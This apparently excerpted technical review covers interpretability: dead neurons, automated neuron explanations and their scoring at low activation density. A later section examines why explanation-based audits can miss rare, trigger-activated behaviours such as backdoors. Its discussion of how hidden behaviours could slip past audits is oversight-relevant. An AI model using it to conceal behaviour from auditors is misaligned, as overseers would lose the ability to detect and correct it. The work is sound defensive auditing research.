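The remedy is to set $b$ to the centre of the activations before training starts. In AlphaFold3, this reduced the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5%. The genomic model Evo1 still had about 58% dead features after training, because four of its 4,096 principal components (independent directions of variation) hold 99% of the variance and few features can compete along them. Rescaling the activations so that all directions vary equally eliminated these dead features too. The problem was milder in language models, where Simon and colleagues could train an autoencoder without dead features on a middle layer of every model they tried.

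The experiments also show that dead features are a fault of the autoencoder, not a property of the model's neurons. On the same layer of the protein model ESM3, about 75% of features were dead after ordinary training, about 25% with AuxK and almost none with a centred bias. With 8,192 features, centring also raised the number of known biological concepts that at least one feature captured from 73 to 127, out of 187. The model's activations already contained the additional 54 concepts, but the autoencoder did not capture them when most of its features were dead.

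## Explaining a rarely active neuron from its examples

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually collect exemplars, the text excerpts on which it is most active, and look for what they have in common. Geva and colleagues asked graduate students to do this for 160 neurons. Since 2023, researchers have used language models for much of this work, which makes it practical to explain every neuron in a model. The procedure works less well for rarely active neurons, because they have few exemplars and because a poor explanation of them can still get a high score.

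### How a language model explains a neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, proposed a procedure that later methods build on:

1. Run a large body of text through the model and keep the excerpts on which the neuron reaches its highest values.
2. Show these excerpts and the neuron's activations to another language model, the explainer, and ask it for a short explanation.
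3. Give the explanation to a simulator, a language model that uses it to predict how active the neuron will be on each token of some other excerpts. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for useless ones.

GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then used the explanation to simulate the neuron's activations. According to OpenAI, over 1,000 explanations (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. Humans wrote better explanations than GPT-4, and the method did worse on larger models. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the stricter claim that a neuron activates on every input that fits its explanation and on no others. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates.

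The research organisation Transluce later explained all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at about 4.6 cents each. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) combined chat conversations with web pages and divided them into three equal parts, for writing, choosing and testing explanations. Because gated neurons can have negative values, they collected the most positive and the most negative exemplars separately. They used the explainer to generate 25 candidate explanations from 10 to 20 exemplars, and the simulator to select the best. In one example, five candidates for the same neuron scored between 0.01 and 0.86, and the best one listed word fragments such as "ab" and "stab".

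On 100 random neurons, the automatic explanations scored 0.61 on average, and a human expert's scored 0.55. The average for GPT-2 had been 0.151, but much of the difference may come from the simulator, which Choi and colleagues had trained for the task. When an ordinary Llama model was the simulator, the same explanations scored 0.38 and 0.34.

Other methods replace simulation with classification. A 2024 method from the research group EleutherAI explains the features of sparse autoencoders rather than neurons, but its scoring works for both. In "detection", a language model uses an explanation to predict which of several excerpts activate the feature. In "fuzzing", certain tokens in the excerpts are marked, and the model predicts whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the feature. Simulation needs about 30 times as much input text as either of these, and its scores correlate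 with theirs at 0.61.

### Few exemplars, or none

A neuron's expected number of activations is its density times the number of tokens. The GPT-2 study used 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, or 3.84 million tokens. Here is how many activations to expect from a neuron in that much text and in larger amounts.

| Activation density | 3.84 million tokens | 20 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
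| 1 in 1,000 | 3,840 | 20,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 38 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 4 | 20 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.4 | 2 | 100 |

A neuron with a density of 1 in 10 million activates twice, on average, in 20 million tokens. If tokens are independent, there is a 14% chance that it never activates in that much text and only a 5% chance that it activates at least five times. In practice, activations tend to cluster, so both activations could come from the same article. The explainer would then be unable to distinguish what the neuron responds to from the rest of the article's subject matter.

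Scoring an explanation also requires exemplars, and these must differ from the ones the explainer saw. Choi and colleagues chose between candidate explanations using the top 20 excerpts from a separate part of the text. For a neuron that fires on 1 in 10 million tokens, it would take about 600 million tokens to provide 20 real activations in each of their three parts of the text.

A shortage of exemplars is easy to notice for a ReLU neuron, because the list of top excerpts includes some with zero activation. A gated neuron's list fills up with nonzero values even when few of them are meaningful. If only two are, the other 18 places in a top 20 go to excerpts on which the neuron's value is slightly higher than usual. The original method may hide from the explainer how small these values are, because it rescales each neuron's activations to run from 0 to 10. Choi and colleagues instead highlight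 tokens above a cutoff, but they lower the cutoff as necessary so that each prompt contains at least three highlighted tokens.

An explainer may well find a pattern in such a list. In an experiment in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), two people independently looked for patterns in sets of ten random sentences. Both found one in 4 of the 29 sets, and only one of them did in another 11. When a language model writes the explanation, it sometimes reports no pattern. On Neuronpedia, a website that publishes neuron explanations, GPT-4 Turbo's entry for a first-layer neuron of GPT-2 Small is that no specific pattern activates it and that it "appears to be non-responsive to the given examples". This is more useful than an invented pattern, but it doesn't show whether the neuron is rarely active, silent or dead.

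Some scoring methods can't include the rarest units. EleutherAI's version of detection draws five active excerpts from each tenth of a feature's activation range, so it needs at least 50 excerpts per feature. For a feature that activates on one in 10 million tokens, collecting that many takes about half a billion tokens of text. Researchers who use less text have to leave such features out, so their published average scores cover only the more active ones.

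The more units are left out of scoring, the more the average can change. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) sampled 150 features from a model that predicts protein structures. A density screen removed nine before scoring, and 17 of the remaining 141 (12.1%) passed the test. Counting the nine as failures would lower the rate only to 11.3%. But in a layer where 70% of neurons are silent, as in some layers of OPT-66B, an average score of 0.6 for the other 30% would drop to 0.18 if the silent neurons counted as zero.

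### A 95% score with almost no correct matches

A neuron with a density of 1 in 10,000 may have an explanation that matches 95% of the tokens that activate it (the explanation's sensitivity) and leaves out 95% of those that don't (its specificity). On a balanced test, with equal numbers of active and inactive tokens, this explanation scores 95%.

In a million tokens of ordinary text, 100 activate the neuron, and the explanation matches 95 of them. It also matches 5% of the other 999,900, which is 49,995 tokens. Only 95 of the 50,090 matches are real activations, so the explanation's precision is about 0.2%.

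The explanation "never active" is right on 99.99% of tokens in ordinary text, so measuring accuracy on such text doesn't solve the problem. The next table compares both with a narrower explanation, which misses more activations but makes only ten false matches in the million tokens.

| | Broad explanation | Narrow explanation | "Never active" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99.999% | 100% |
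| Score on a balanced test | 95% | 90% | 50% |
| Accuracy on ordinary text | 95% | 99.997% | 99.99% |
| Precision on ordinary text | 0.2% | 89% | no matches |

The balanced test scores the broad explanation higher than the narrow one, although the narrow one is far more useful. Accuracy on ordinary text is higher for the narrow explanation, but "never active" scores almost as well as the best explanation.

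A small test also doesn't reveal the difference between the first two explanations. An explanation that matches none of ten inactive examples could still match up to 26% of all inactive examples, at 95% confidence, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. For false matches to be no more common than real activations, this neuron's explanation must match no more than about 1 in 10,000 inactive tokens. Confirming that at the same confidence level would take about 30,000 inactive tokens with no false matches.

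The problem is milder when a test classifies whole excerpts. If activations are independent, about 0.6% of 64-token excerpts contain an activation at this density. An explanation with 95% sensitivity and specificity for excerpts would be correct for about 11% of the excerpts it matches, which is much better than 0.2% but still poor.

### Scores that work at low density

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compared 18 ways of scoring explanations. They made a correct explanation worse in two ways. One test removed half the matches at random, as if the explanation were too specific. The other doubled the number of matches by adding false ones at random, as if the explanation were too general. A reliable score should fall in both tests.

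F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens that both match the explanation and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

| Score | Correct explanation | Half the matches removed | Matches doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.99995 |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
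| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which a balanced test also measures. It hardly decreases when half of all matches are false, because 100 false matches are a tiny share of 999,900 inactive tokens. Oikarinen and colleagues counted a decrease only if it was larger than 0.001, so this one would be too small to count and balanced accuracy would fail.

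On vision and language models, five scores passed every test: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Accuracy, balanced accuracy, sensitivity and precision were among those that failed at least one. Low density, meaning that a unit is active on few inputs, explains most of the failures. For units active on more than 10% of inputs, every score except sensitivity detected the added matches. As density decreased, the failing scores responded less to these matches.

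A score that passes may still be bad at finding the right explanation. The study tested this on units whose correct explanation was known, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, by measuring how consistently each score ranked correct explanations above wrong ones. Correlation did best, with 0.88 out of 1, while F1 reached 0.81 and balanced accuracy 0.80. Balanced accuracy may have done well because many of the wrong explanations were about something else, and that is easier to detect than an explanation that is slightly too broad.

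The choice of test examples matters as much as the formula. Correlation passed both tests on a random sample of inputs, but it failed the test with added matches when half the inputs came from the neuron's strongest activations. Bills and colleagues also mixed top-activating and random inputs, as did Choi and colleagues, who used 20 top excerpts and only five random ones for each neuron. *Beyond Top Activations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, points out that crowdsourced evaluations typically show people only the highest-activating inputs, which amounts to measuring sensitivity alone.

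EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the explanation is only "the word 'stop'", a simulator can mark every "stop" as active and still get a high correlation, because the top excerpts contain the word only where the feature is active. The random excerpts are supposed to expose this mistake, but five excerpts of 65 tokens contain 325 tokens in total. If "stop" is one token in 10,000, there is only a 3% chance that it appears in at least one of them.

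A random sample with the correct proportions would solve this, but for a rare neuron nearly all of it would be inactive. Testing every active token and only a sample of the inactive ones requires fewer tests, and weighting the inactive ones restores the correct proportions. With 100 active tokens and 10,000 of the 999,900 inactive ones, each sampled inactive token would count about 100 times. The precision estimate would be rough, since each false match in the sample would add about 100 to the estimated number in the full text.

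EleutherAI also suggests choosing difficult counterexamples from text that activates similar features, which is more likely to contain a "stop" without "don't". Another option is to have a language model write text that fits the explanation and check whether the feature activates. EleutherAI found that for many explanations it didn't. This method could work for neurons with hardly any exemplars, but Oikarinen and colleagues warn that tests based on generated text favour explanations that are too specific. For example, an explanation that covers only one of a neuron's five meanings can get a perfect score.

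### The same unit explained from different corpora

Even a good score on representative text applies only to the corpus the text came from. Bolukbasi and colleagues found the ten sentences in each of several corpora that most strongly activated a unit of BERT. For unit 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels had characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Each list alone would suggest a clear but different explanation.

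Two annotators both saw a pattern in 20 of 25 such lists. Across four corpora, each unit showed an average of 2.5 different patterns. One reason is that each corpus covers a narrow part of the language. A linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from using BERT's internal representation of it. The ranges of a unit's top ten activations in two corpora also overlapped in only 38% of comparisons, so the strongest examples from one corpus could activate the unit less than those from another.

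These units were coordinates of BERT's final output for a whole sentence, not feed-forward neurons. The architecture gives such coordinates no special status, and random directions produced patterns just as often (27 of 33 lists). The coordinates also have a value on every sentence, so the experiment isn't about rare activations. It is therefore only indirect evidence about neurons, although the problem it describes could easily be worse for rarely active ones.

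For example, suppose a ReLU neuron is active on one in 10,000 tokens of court opinions and one in 10,000 tokens of chess articles, and nowhere else. A corpus with a million tokens of court opinions and 10,000 tokens of chess articles would provide about 100 examples from court opinions and one from chess. An explanation that mentioned only the law would get a nearly perfect F1 on new text from the same corpus, but would miss every activation on a chess website. None of the scores can correct for this. OpenAI said its own explanations could do very badly on unfamiliar text even if their scores were high.

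*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the problem is less serious for neurons that predict one particular next token, because they are more likely to behave consistently across contexts. Each set of exemplars in the study also came from at least two of the many smaller datasets that make up the Pile. This is somewhat reassuring, but the paper acknowledges that a neuron could still be misleading if its strongest activations all occur in one kind of text.

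### Meanings that the strongest exemplars leave out

A neuron's strongest activations may also represent only one of its meanings. If it activates at 5 to 10 on legal terms and 1 to 4 on recipes, the top 20 excerpts will all be about law, however common recipes are. Drawing 20 excerpts at random from all that activate the neuron would avoid this. Even if only a fifth of its activations came from recipes, the chance of drawing none of these would be $0.8^{20}$, or about 1%.

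EleutherAI tested explanations of sparse autoencoder features. Explanations based only on the top excerpts were too narrow and scored worse than those based on excerpts from the whole range of activations. Weak activations were also harder to explain, since they tended to have less to do with the feature's main meaning. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they used only the top exemplars, and that neurons with a large influence on an answer often have activations below the range of those exemplars. Users of their explanations found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible.

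*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives each neuron several explanations. A language model lists everything that the neuron's top exemplars might have in common, splits the list into single conditions and groups similar ones. Each group gets its own explanation, which the model revises over about five rounds to raise its score. The method found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in selected layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. The revisions raised the average score by about 0.05 to 0.10, for instance from 0.45 to 0.51 in Llama's fifth layer.

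These meanings come from the strongest activations, so the method could still miss the recipes. It also leaves fewer exemplars for each meaning. Twenty exemplars split evenly among five meanings give four each, and if a neuron has only two exemplars, they can cover at most two meanings.

One advantage of a rare neuron, though, is that a language model can read all of its activations, strong and weak, if there are only 200 in 20 million tokens. A neuron that is active on a tenth of all tokens has too many activations to read, so its explanation has to come from a small selection.

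### Are rare neurons easier to explain?

A rarely active neuron should be easier to explain, as long as there are enough examples of its activations. A neuron that detects one word is rarely active and has a simple explanation, but one that is active on a third of all tokens is unlikely to have a short and specific one. EleutherAI describes a feature like this, which was active on many function words and punctuation marks with nothing obvious in common. The researchers understood it only when they looked at its effect on the model's output, where it made words like "she" and "her" more likely.

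The most direct evidence comes from *Sparse Transformer*, in which Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on short children's stories. Each of the model's five layers has 8,192 ReLU neurons but keeps only the eight largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so at most 0.1% of the neurons are active on any token. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation from the examples that activated the neuron most strongly. It then used the explanation to classify 20 new examples, ten on which the neuron was active and ten on which it was inactive. The researchers ran the same test on ordinary "dense" models, which don't limit how many neurons can be active.

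| Model | Neurons per layer | Average accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, with the same prediction error as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, with the same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model scored 43% higher than the dense model with the same prediction error. Guessing would give a score of 0.5, so the sparse model's advantage over guessing is about three and a half times the dense model's. Width alone can't explain the result, because the equally wide dense model scored only 0.667.

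But this test is balanced, so 0.866 is a poor guide to precision on ordinary text. If GPT-4o-mini was equally accurate on active and silent examples, and a neuron was active on 0.1% of tokens, only about 0.6% of the tokens judged to match the explanation would be real activations. For 64-token excerpts, around 30% of the matches would contain one. The test may also be easier for rare neurons. If a neuron is active only on loud noises, ten random silent examples will rarely mention any sound, so even a vague explanation such as "sounds" would separate them from the active ones. For a neuron that is active on a third of all tokens, the silent examples look much more like the active ones. Some of the gap between the models could therefore come from the test.

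Two other results suggest that the neurons themselves are simpler. Korznikov and colleagues examined 20 random neurons by hand, including their weaker activations, and found a specific concept for each, such as planning verbs or the moral at the end of a story. They also trained a dense layer to imitate a sparse one, and each dense neuron combined about 150 of the sparse neurons. The researchers were judging their own model when they examined neurons by hand, but together the two results make it unlikely that the test produced the whole difference.

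The implications for rare neurons in ordinary models are less clear. The sparse model was limited to eight active neurons per token throughout training, which forced its neurons to specialise, whereas neurons in ordinary models can be rare for other reasons. Every 1,000 steps, the researchers also gave new random weights to any neuron with a density below 5 in a million. The experiment therefore favours neurons with a density of around one in 1,000 and provides little evidence about those that activate once in 10 million tokens. Stories for small children also contain fewer unusual subjects than web text.

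Other evidence is mixed. OpenAI reported that training models with different activation functions improved explanation scores, and one of the functions it tested was designed for sparsity. But Korznikov and colleagues cite an earlier finding that making neurons less active on average can hide their multiple meanings without removing them. In the protein model, Jedryszek and Crook deliberately sampled features with fairly low densities. They showed a language model four excerpts that activated a feature and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Only 12% passed, so low density was not enough to make the sampled features recognisable, although protein features may be harder to recognise than features of English text.

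All of this evidence comes from comparing different models or from a single range of densities. No published study seems to plot explanation quality against density for the neurons of one language model. Transluce's database would be a good place to start, since it contains explanations and scores for every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Someone would need to choose an activation threshold, count how often each neuron exceeds it, and rescore the explanations on text with the natural share of inactive tokens. The existing scores come mostly from top-activating excerpts, so a rarely active neuron whose explanation is far too broad could score as well as one whose explanation is exactly right.

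## What audits based on neuron explanations can miss

An explanation-based audit checks a model for unwanted behaviour by reading explanations of its neurons or features. Suppose an auditor suspects that a coding model writes insecure code whenever a user mentions a certain company. The auditor runs a lot of text through the model, has a language model explain every neuron, and searches the explanations for anything related to the company or insecure code.

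If the search turns up a suspicious neuron, the auditor can test it by changing its activation and checking what the model then writes. That finding stands even if most other neurons have no explanation. If the search turns up nothing, the auditor needs three premises to conclude that the model doesn't have the behaviour:

1. The auditor saw every neuron that could drive the behaviour active.
2. The explanations of these neurons hold on text outside the sample.
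3. Someone who reads the explanations would recognise the behaviour.

Attention layers fall outside this argument altogether, so even a sound version of it covers only what the feed-forward layers do.

### How much text it takes to see a rare neuron

A neuron with density $p$ activates at least once in $N$ independent tokens with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. This probability reaches 95% when $N$ is about $3/p$, which is the $3/N$ bound for silent neurons solved for $N$. But one activation is not enough to explain a neuron. For a 95% chance of at least 20 activations, the auditor needs about $28/p$ tokens.

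| Activation density | Tokens for one activation | Tokens for 20 activations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 28,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.8 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 280 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 28 billion |

These figures are for a single neuron, but the premise is about all of them. If 1,000 neurons each have a density of 1 in 10 million, about 50 will never activate in a sample of 30 million tokens, on average. For a 95% chance of seeing all 1,000 activate at least once, the auditor needs about $\ln(1{,}000/0.05)/p$ tokens, or 99 million. Activations cluster within texts, so the real requirements are higher.

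Whether a density is low enough to ignore depends on how much people use the model. A neuron that never activates on a billion tokens could still have a density of 3 in a billion. If the model processes 100 billion tokens a day, that neuron could activate 300 times a day.

Gated neurons make the premise harder to state because the auditor has to choose a threshold for "active". For example, the function of the OLMo neuron that promotes "again" was clear only on tokens where its values were small, so an auditor could see it active thousands of times without learning what it does.

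### Targeted prompts raise the density

A neuron's density is an average over kinds of text, so an auditor can raise it by choosing texts in which the neuron is active more often. For example, a neuron that is active on 1% of the tokens in texts about the company, and nowhere else, has a density of 1% when measured only on those texts and a lower density when other texts are included.

| Sample | Share of text about the company | Density | Tokens for a 95% chance of one activation |
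|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Business news | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Prompts about the company | all | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Novels from before the company existed | none | 0 | no amount is enough |

A few hundred well-chosen tokens, spread over several prompts, are as useful as 30 million ordinary ones. Even knowing roughly where to look, such as in business news, reduces the number of tokens needed by a factor of 100.

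All of this depends on guessing the subject well, and some triggers are nearly impossible to guess. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a program with a bug that appears only when the input is the hexadecimal number deadbeef. There are about 4.3 billion numbers of that length, so random testing would almost never find the bug. A model that misbehaves only after one particular string of ten tokens would be far harder to catch.

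Examples from such a narrow sample can also mislead, because a neuron that responds to all large companies will look as if it responds only to this one.

### A small average effect can hide a large one

A neuron that rarely activates can have a large effect on the few tokens that activate it even if its average effect is small, so an auditor can't dismiss it based on the average alone.

Suppose a neuron is active on one token in 10 million and raises the probability of insecure code from 0.1% to 90% when it is active. Averaged over all tokens, it raises the probability by about 0.000009 percentage points. A neuron that is active on half of all tokens and raises the probability by 0.000018 percentage points each time has the same average effect, even though its effect is always too small to notice.

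Averages this small also cannot be distinguished from measurement noise. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set single weights to zero and measured how much the average prediction error changed. They treated changes below 0.000001 as noise. A weight that raised the error by 5 on one token in 10 million would change the average by half that threshold, so it would appear to have no function. They also compared the model's predictions token by token, which would reveal the effect only if the text included a token the weight affects.

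None of this means that rare neurons usually have large effects.

### Explanations that fit only the sample

When a neuron rarely activates, an explainer has few examples to work from, and common scores barely penalise an explanation that is much too broad. An explanation can therefore seem accurate on the auditor's text and fail on other text.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim measured how often this happens to explanations of single weights. For each weight, they found the tokens whose predictions changed most when the weight was removed. A language model then proposed up to 100 short Python rules to describe those tokens, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere and put it back only where the rule applied. They counted a rule as good if this recovered at least 75% of the lost accuracy and putting the weight back everywhere else recovered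 at most 25%.

The test used the text from which the rule was written, new text, and ten further samples. On those ten samples, the average score had to reliably exceed the threshold. Two of the four models are "sparse", meaning that training forced 98% or 99% of their weights to zero. The reported percentages cover only the non-zero weights.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten samples |
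|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

For Pythia, 30 times as many rules passed on the original text as held up across the ten samples. Weights are smaller units than neurons, and the rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so these rates don't apply to neuron explanations. They are still a good reason to distrust any explanation that nobody has tested on new text.

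Even the strictest column leaves two gaps that matter for an audit. First, all the samples came from the same kind of text, and the researchers left open whether the rules would hold on other kinds. Unwanted behaviour may well occur on unusual text. Second, the test accepts rules that apply to as many as half of all tokens. If a weight matters on one token in a million, restoring it on half a million others changes nothing, so a rule too broad to be useful can get a perfect score.

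### Explanations that don't suggest the behaviour

Most neuron explanations describe the inputs that activate a neuron, but an auditor wants to know what the neuron makes the model do. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this difference in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the neurons that lead Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to answer "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They then read the explanations that Choi and colleagues had published for those neurons.

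Their method found 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with particularly meaningful explanations and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". One neuron in the "say Austin" group has an explanation about words ending in "un", and one in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston. These labels make sense to someone who already knows the question and the answer, but anyone who came across "words ending in 'un'" in a list of 458,752 explanations would have no reason to connect it with state capitals. The researchers also had an earlier study of a different model to guide them, which had found the same six categories.

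An audit could miss a rare behaviour that depends on neurons that do nothing else, because they would be inactive until the behaviour occurs. Research on backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, has linked some of them to units that are inactive on ordinary data. An audit could also miss a behaviour that depends on neurons that are often active, but rarely in that combination. Pei and colleagues imagine an image classifier with one neuron for noses and one for the colour red, which mistakes a clown for a car when both are strongly active. Ordinary photographs would activate each neuron many times, and both would have accurate, harmless explanations. Running a model on more text would help auditors find neurons dedicated to a rare behaviour, but in the clown example the auditor has already seen both neurons active and still doesn't know about the mistake.

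### Neuron coverage, a precedent from software testing

Software engineers have tried to use neuron activity to measure how thoroughly they have tested a network. They started from code coverage, the share of a program's code that runs during testing. Pei and colleagues found code coverage useless for neural networks because, in most of the systems they tested, a single random input ran all of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons. They proposed neuron coverage instead, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input.

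In neuron coverage testing, a neuron is uncovered if it stays silent on every test input. The hope is that tests that activate every neuron will test everything the network can do, which resembles the audit's first premise.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked whether test sets with higher neuron coverage are better. They created over 200,000 altered images for eight image and driving models, using a method designed to activate more neurons, and compared 2,095 test sets. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of errors found, and 33 showed a negative correlation. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a negative correlation in 44 of 64 results.

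They conclude that coverage is a bad thing to maximise, not that it is useless. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) similarly reports that Yan and colleagues found that retraining models on tests chosen for coverage didn't improve the models as coverage rose.

In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence for language models. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and measured the model's neuron coverage at three thresholds.

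| Threshold | Llama 2 | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| 0.50 | 60.3% | 99.9% | 97.0% |
| 0.75 | 37.1% | 83.0% | 70.1% |

They then made small changes to the texts. Some, such as misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne", led the model to a wrong answer, and others left its answer unchanged. Averaged over all coverage measures and model types, adding the texts with wrong answers raised coverage only about 0.3 percentage points more than adding the harmless ones, so most of the increase came from the texts being new.

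BERT's result at the lowest threshold is the clearest evidence that near-complete neuron coverage didn't rule out errors. Texts that it classified correctly had already activated practically every neuron, and a single misspelling could still make it fail.

The study is less informative about neurons that rarely activate, because Ren and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over all the tokens in a text. A neuron with a value of 1 on one token out of 50 and zero on the rest has an average of 0.02, well below every threshold in the table. Coverage worked better as a measure of variety, rising with the diversity of the texts in 26 of 33 configurations and with the balance between categories in 30.

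High coverage is weak evidence that a model is safe, but an auditor can still use a list of uncovered neurons to find where they have no evidence.

### Reading a neuron's weights

An auditor can examine the weights of a silent neuron without ever seeing it activate. *Circuit Insights* describes a systematic way of doing this for transcoders, separate networks that imitate a feed-forward layer using sparse features. The method, by Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, is called WeightLens and has three steps:

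1. Multiply the feature's input weights by the vector of every token in the vocabulary, and keep tokens with exceptionally high results. Do the same with the output vector to find the next tokens that the feature promotes.
2. Find features in earlier layers whose output vectors match this feature's input weights unusually well, and add the tokens that activate them to the list of candidates.
3. Run the candidates through the model and keep those that really activate the feature.

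The last step is necessary because some tokens score highly by chance. For GPT-2, the cutoff was four standard deviations. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a feature with random weights would be expected to have one or two tokens above that cutoff in a vocabulary of about 50,000.

Candidate descriptions passed the check for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. For these features, the descriptions were about as good as ones written from exemplars, or better on some measures. The method misses features that depend on context, which were especially common in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama.

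Density matters much less here. A neuron that detects a rare word activates as soon as someone runs that word through the model, even if the word appears once in a billion tokens. An auditor could run each vocabulary token through the model by itself, without examining the weights. For a vocabulary of 60,000, this takes 60,000 short runs and should expose any neuron that detects a single token regardless of what precedes it. Testing every two-token sequence would take 3.6 billion runs, so this approach doesn't extend far beyond single tokens.

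For a neuron that depends on several words of context, the weights provide only an untested guess about what it does. The tokens promoted by its output vector are also hard to confirm, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn that they can be noisy. Raw neurons may be harder to interpret than transcoder features, which training pushes toward single meanings. Gerstner and Schütze interpreted some gated neurons from their weights, but they needed examples from four sign combinations to confirm one of their clearest cases.

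### Tracing the neurons behind one observed behaviour

An auditor who has seen the unwanted behaviour even once does not need to explain every neuron. Arora and colleagues showed that a small set of neurons can account for a particular behaviour. Researchers call these neurons and the connections between them a circuit.

Researchers can find a circuit by scoring every neuron on an input. The score is the neuron's activation multiplied by a gradient, which estimates how much the output would change if the activation changed. A neuron with an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3 scores 0.6. Gradients through a deep network are noisy, so the researchers compute them in a simplified version of the model that holds the effects of attention, normalisation and the SiLU curve fixed at their values for that input. The neurons with the highest scores form the circuit.

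Their main test was subject-verb agreement in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads the start of a sentence, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers chose neurons using 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences for each of four sentence types, and evaluated the circuit on 40 other pairs. They measured $m$, the difference between the scores of the correct and the incorrect verb, while holding every neuron outside the circuit at its average value. The circuit's faithfulness is

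$$\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{none})}$$

where "none" means that all neurons are at their averages. If the full model prefers the right verb by 4, the circuit alone by 3.8 and the model with averaged neurons by 0, faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, in which they averaged only the circuit's neurons. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the preference should then disappear.

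About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both tests. Sparse autoencoder features did no better, although many researchers had assumed neurons were too tangled for this kind of analysis. Much of the improvement came from analysing the neurons' own values instead of the layer's output, which combines them. Analysing the output required circuits about 100 times as large.

The capital-city study tested whether circuits also show how the model reaches an answer. The researchers multiplied the activations of each group of neurons by a constant. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top prediction in a way that fitted the group's label. When they weakened the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. A single neuron from the "say a capital" group, out of hundreds of thousands in the model, could switch the top answer from the capital to the state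 in most of 50 similar questions.

These scores don't depend on density. A neuron that is active on one token in a billion gets a high score if the input contains that token and the neuron affects the answer. Tracing therefore works well for rarely active neurons, as long as somebody has an input that triggers the behaviour. Without one, tracing can't find the neuron, because a ReLU neuron with a value of zero has a score of zero.

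The method also leaves a good deal of judgement to people. The researchers excluded 12 neurons by hand and acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Subject-verb agreement is also much simpler than any behaviour likely to worry an auditor.

### Searching for inputs that activate silent neurons

An auditor who has no triggering input can try to construct one. Pei and colleagues did this for image and malware classifiers. They calculated how each part of an input affected a chosen neuron, changed the input slightly to raise the neuron's value, and repeated this many times. They also looked for inputs on which several similar models disagreed, since at least one of the models had to be wrong. These inputs activated 34.4% more neurons on average than the same number of random ones.

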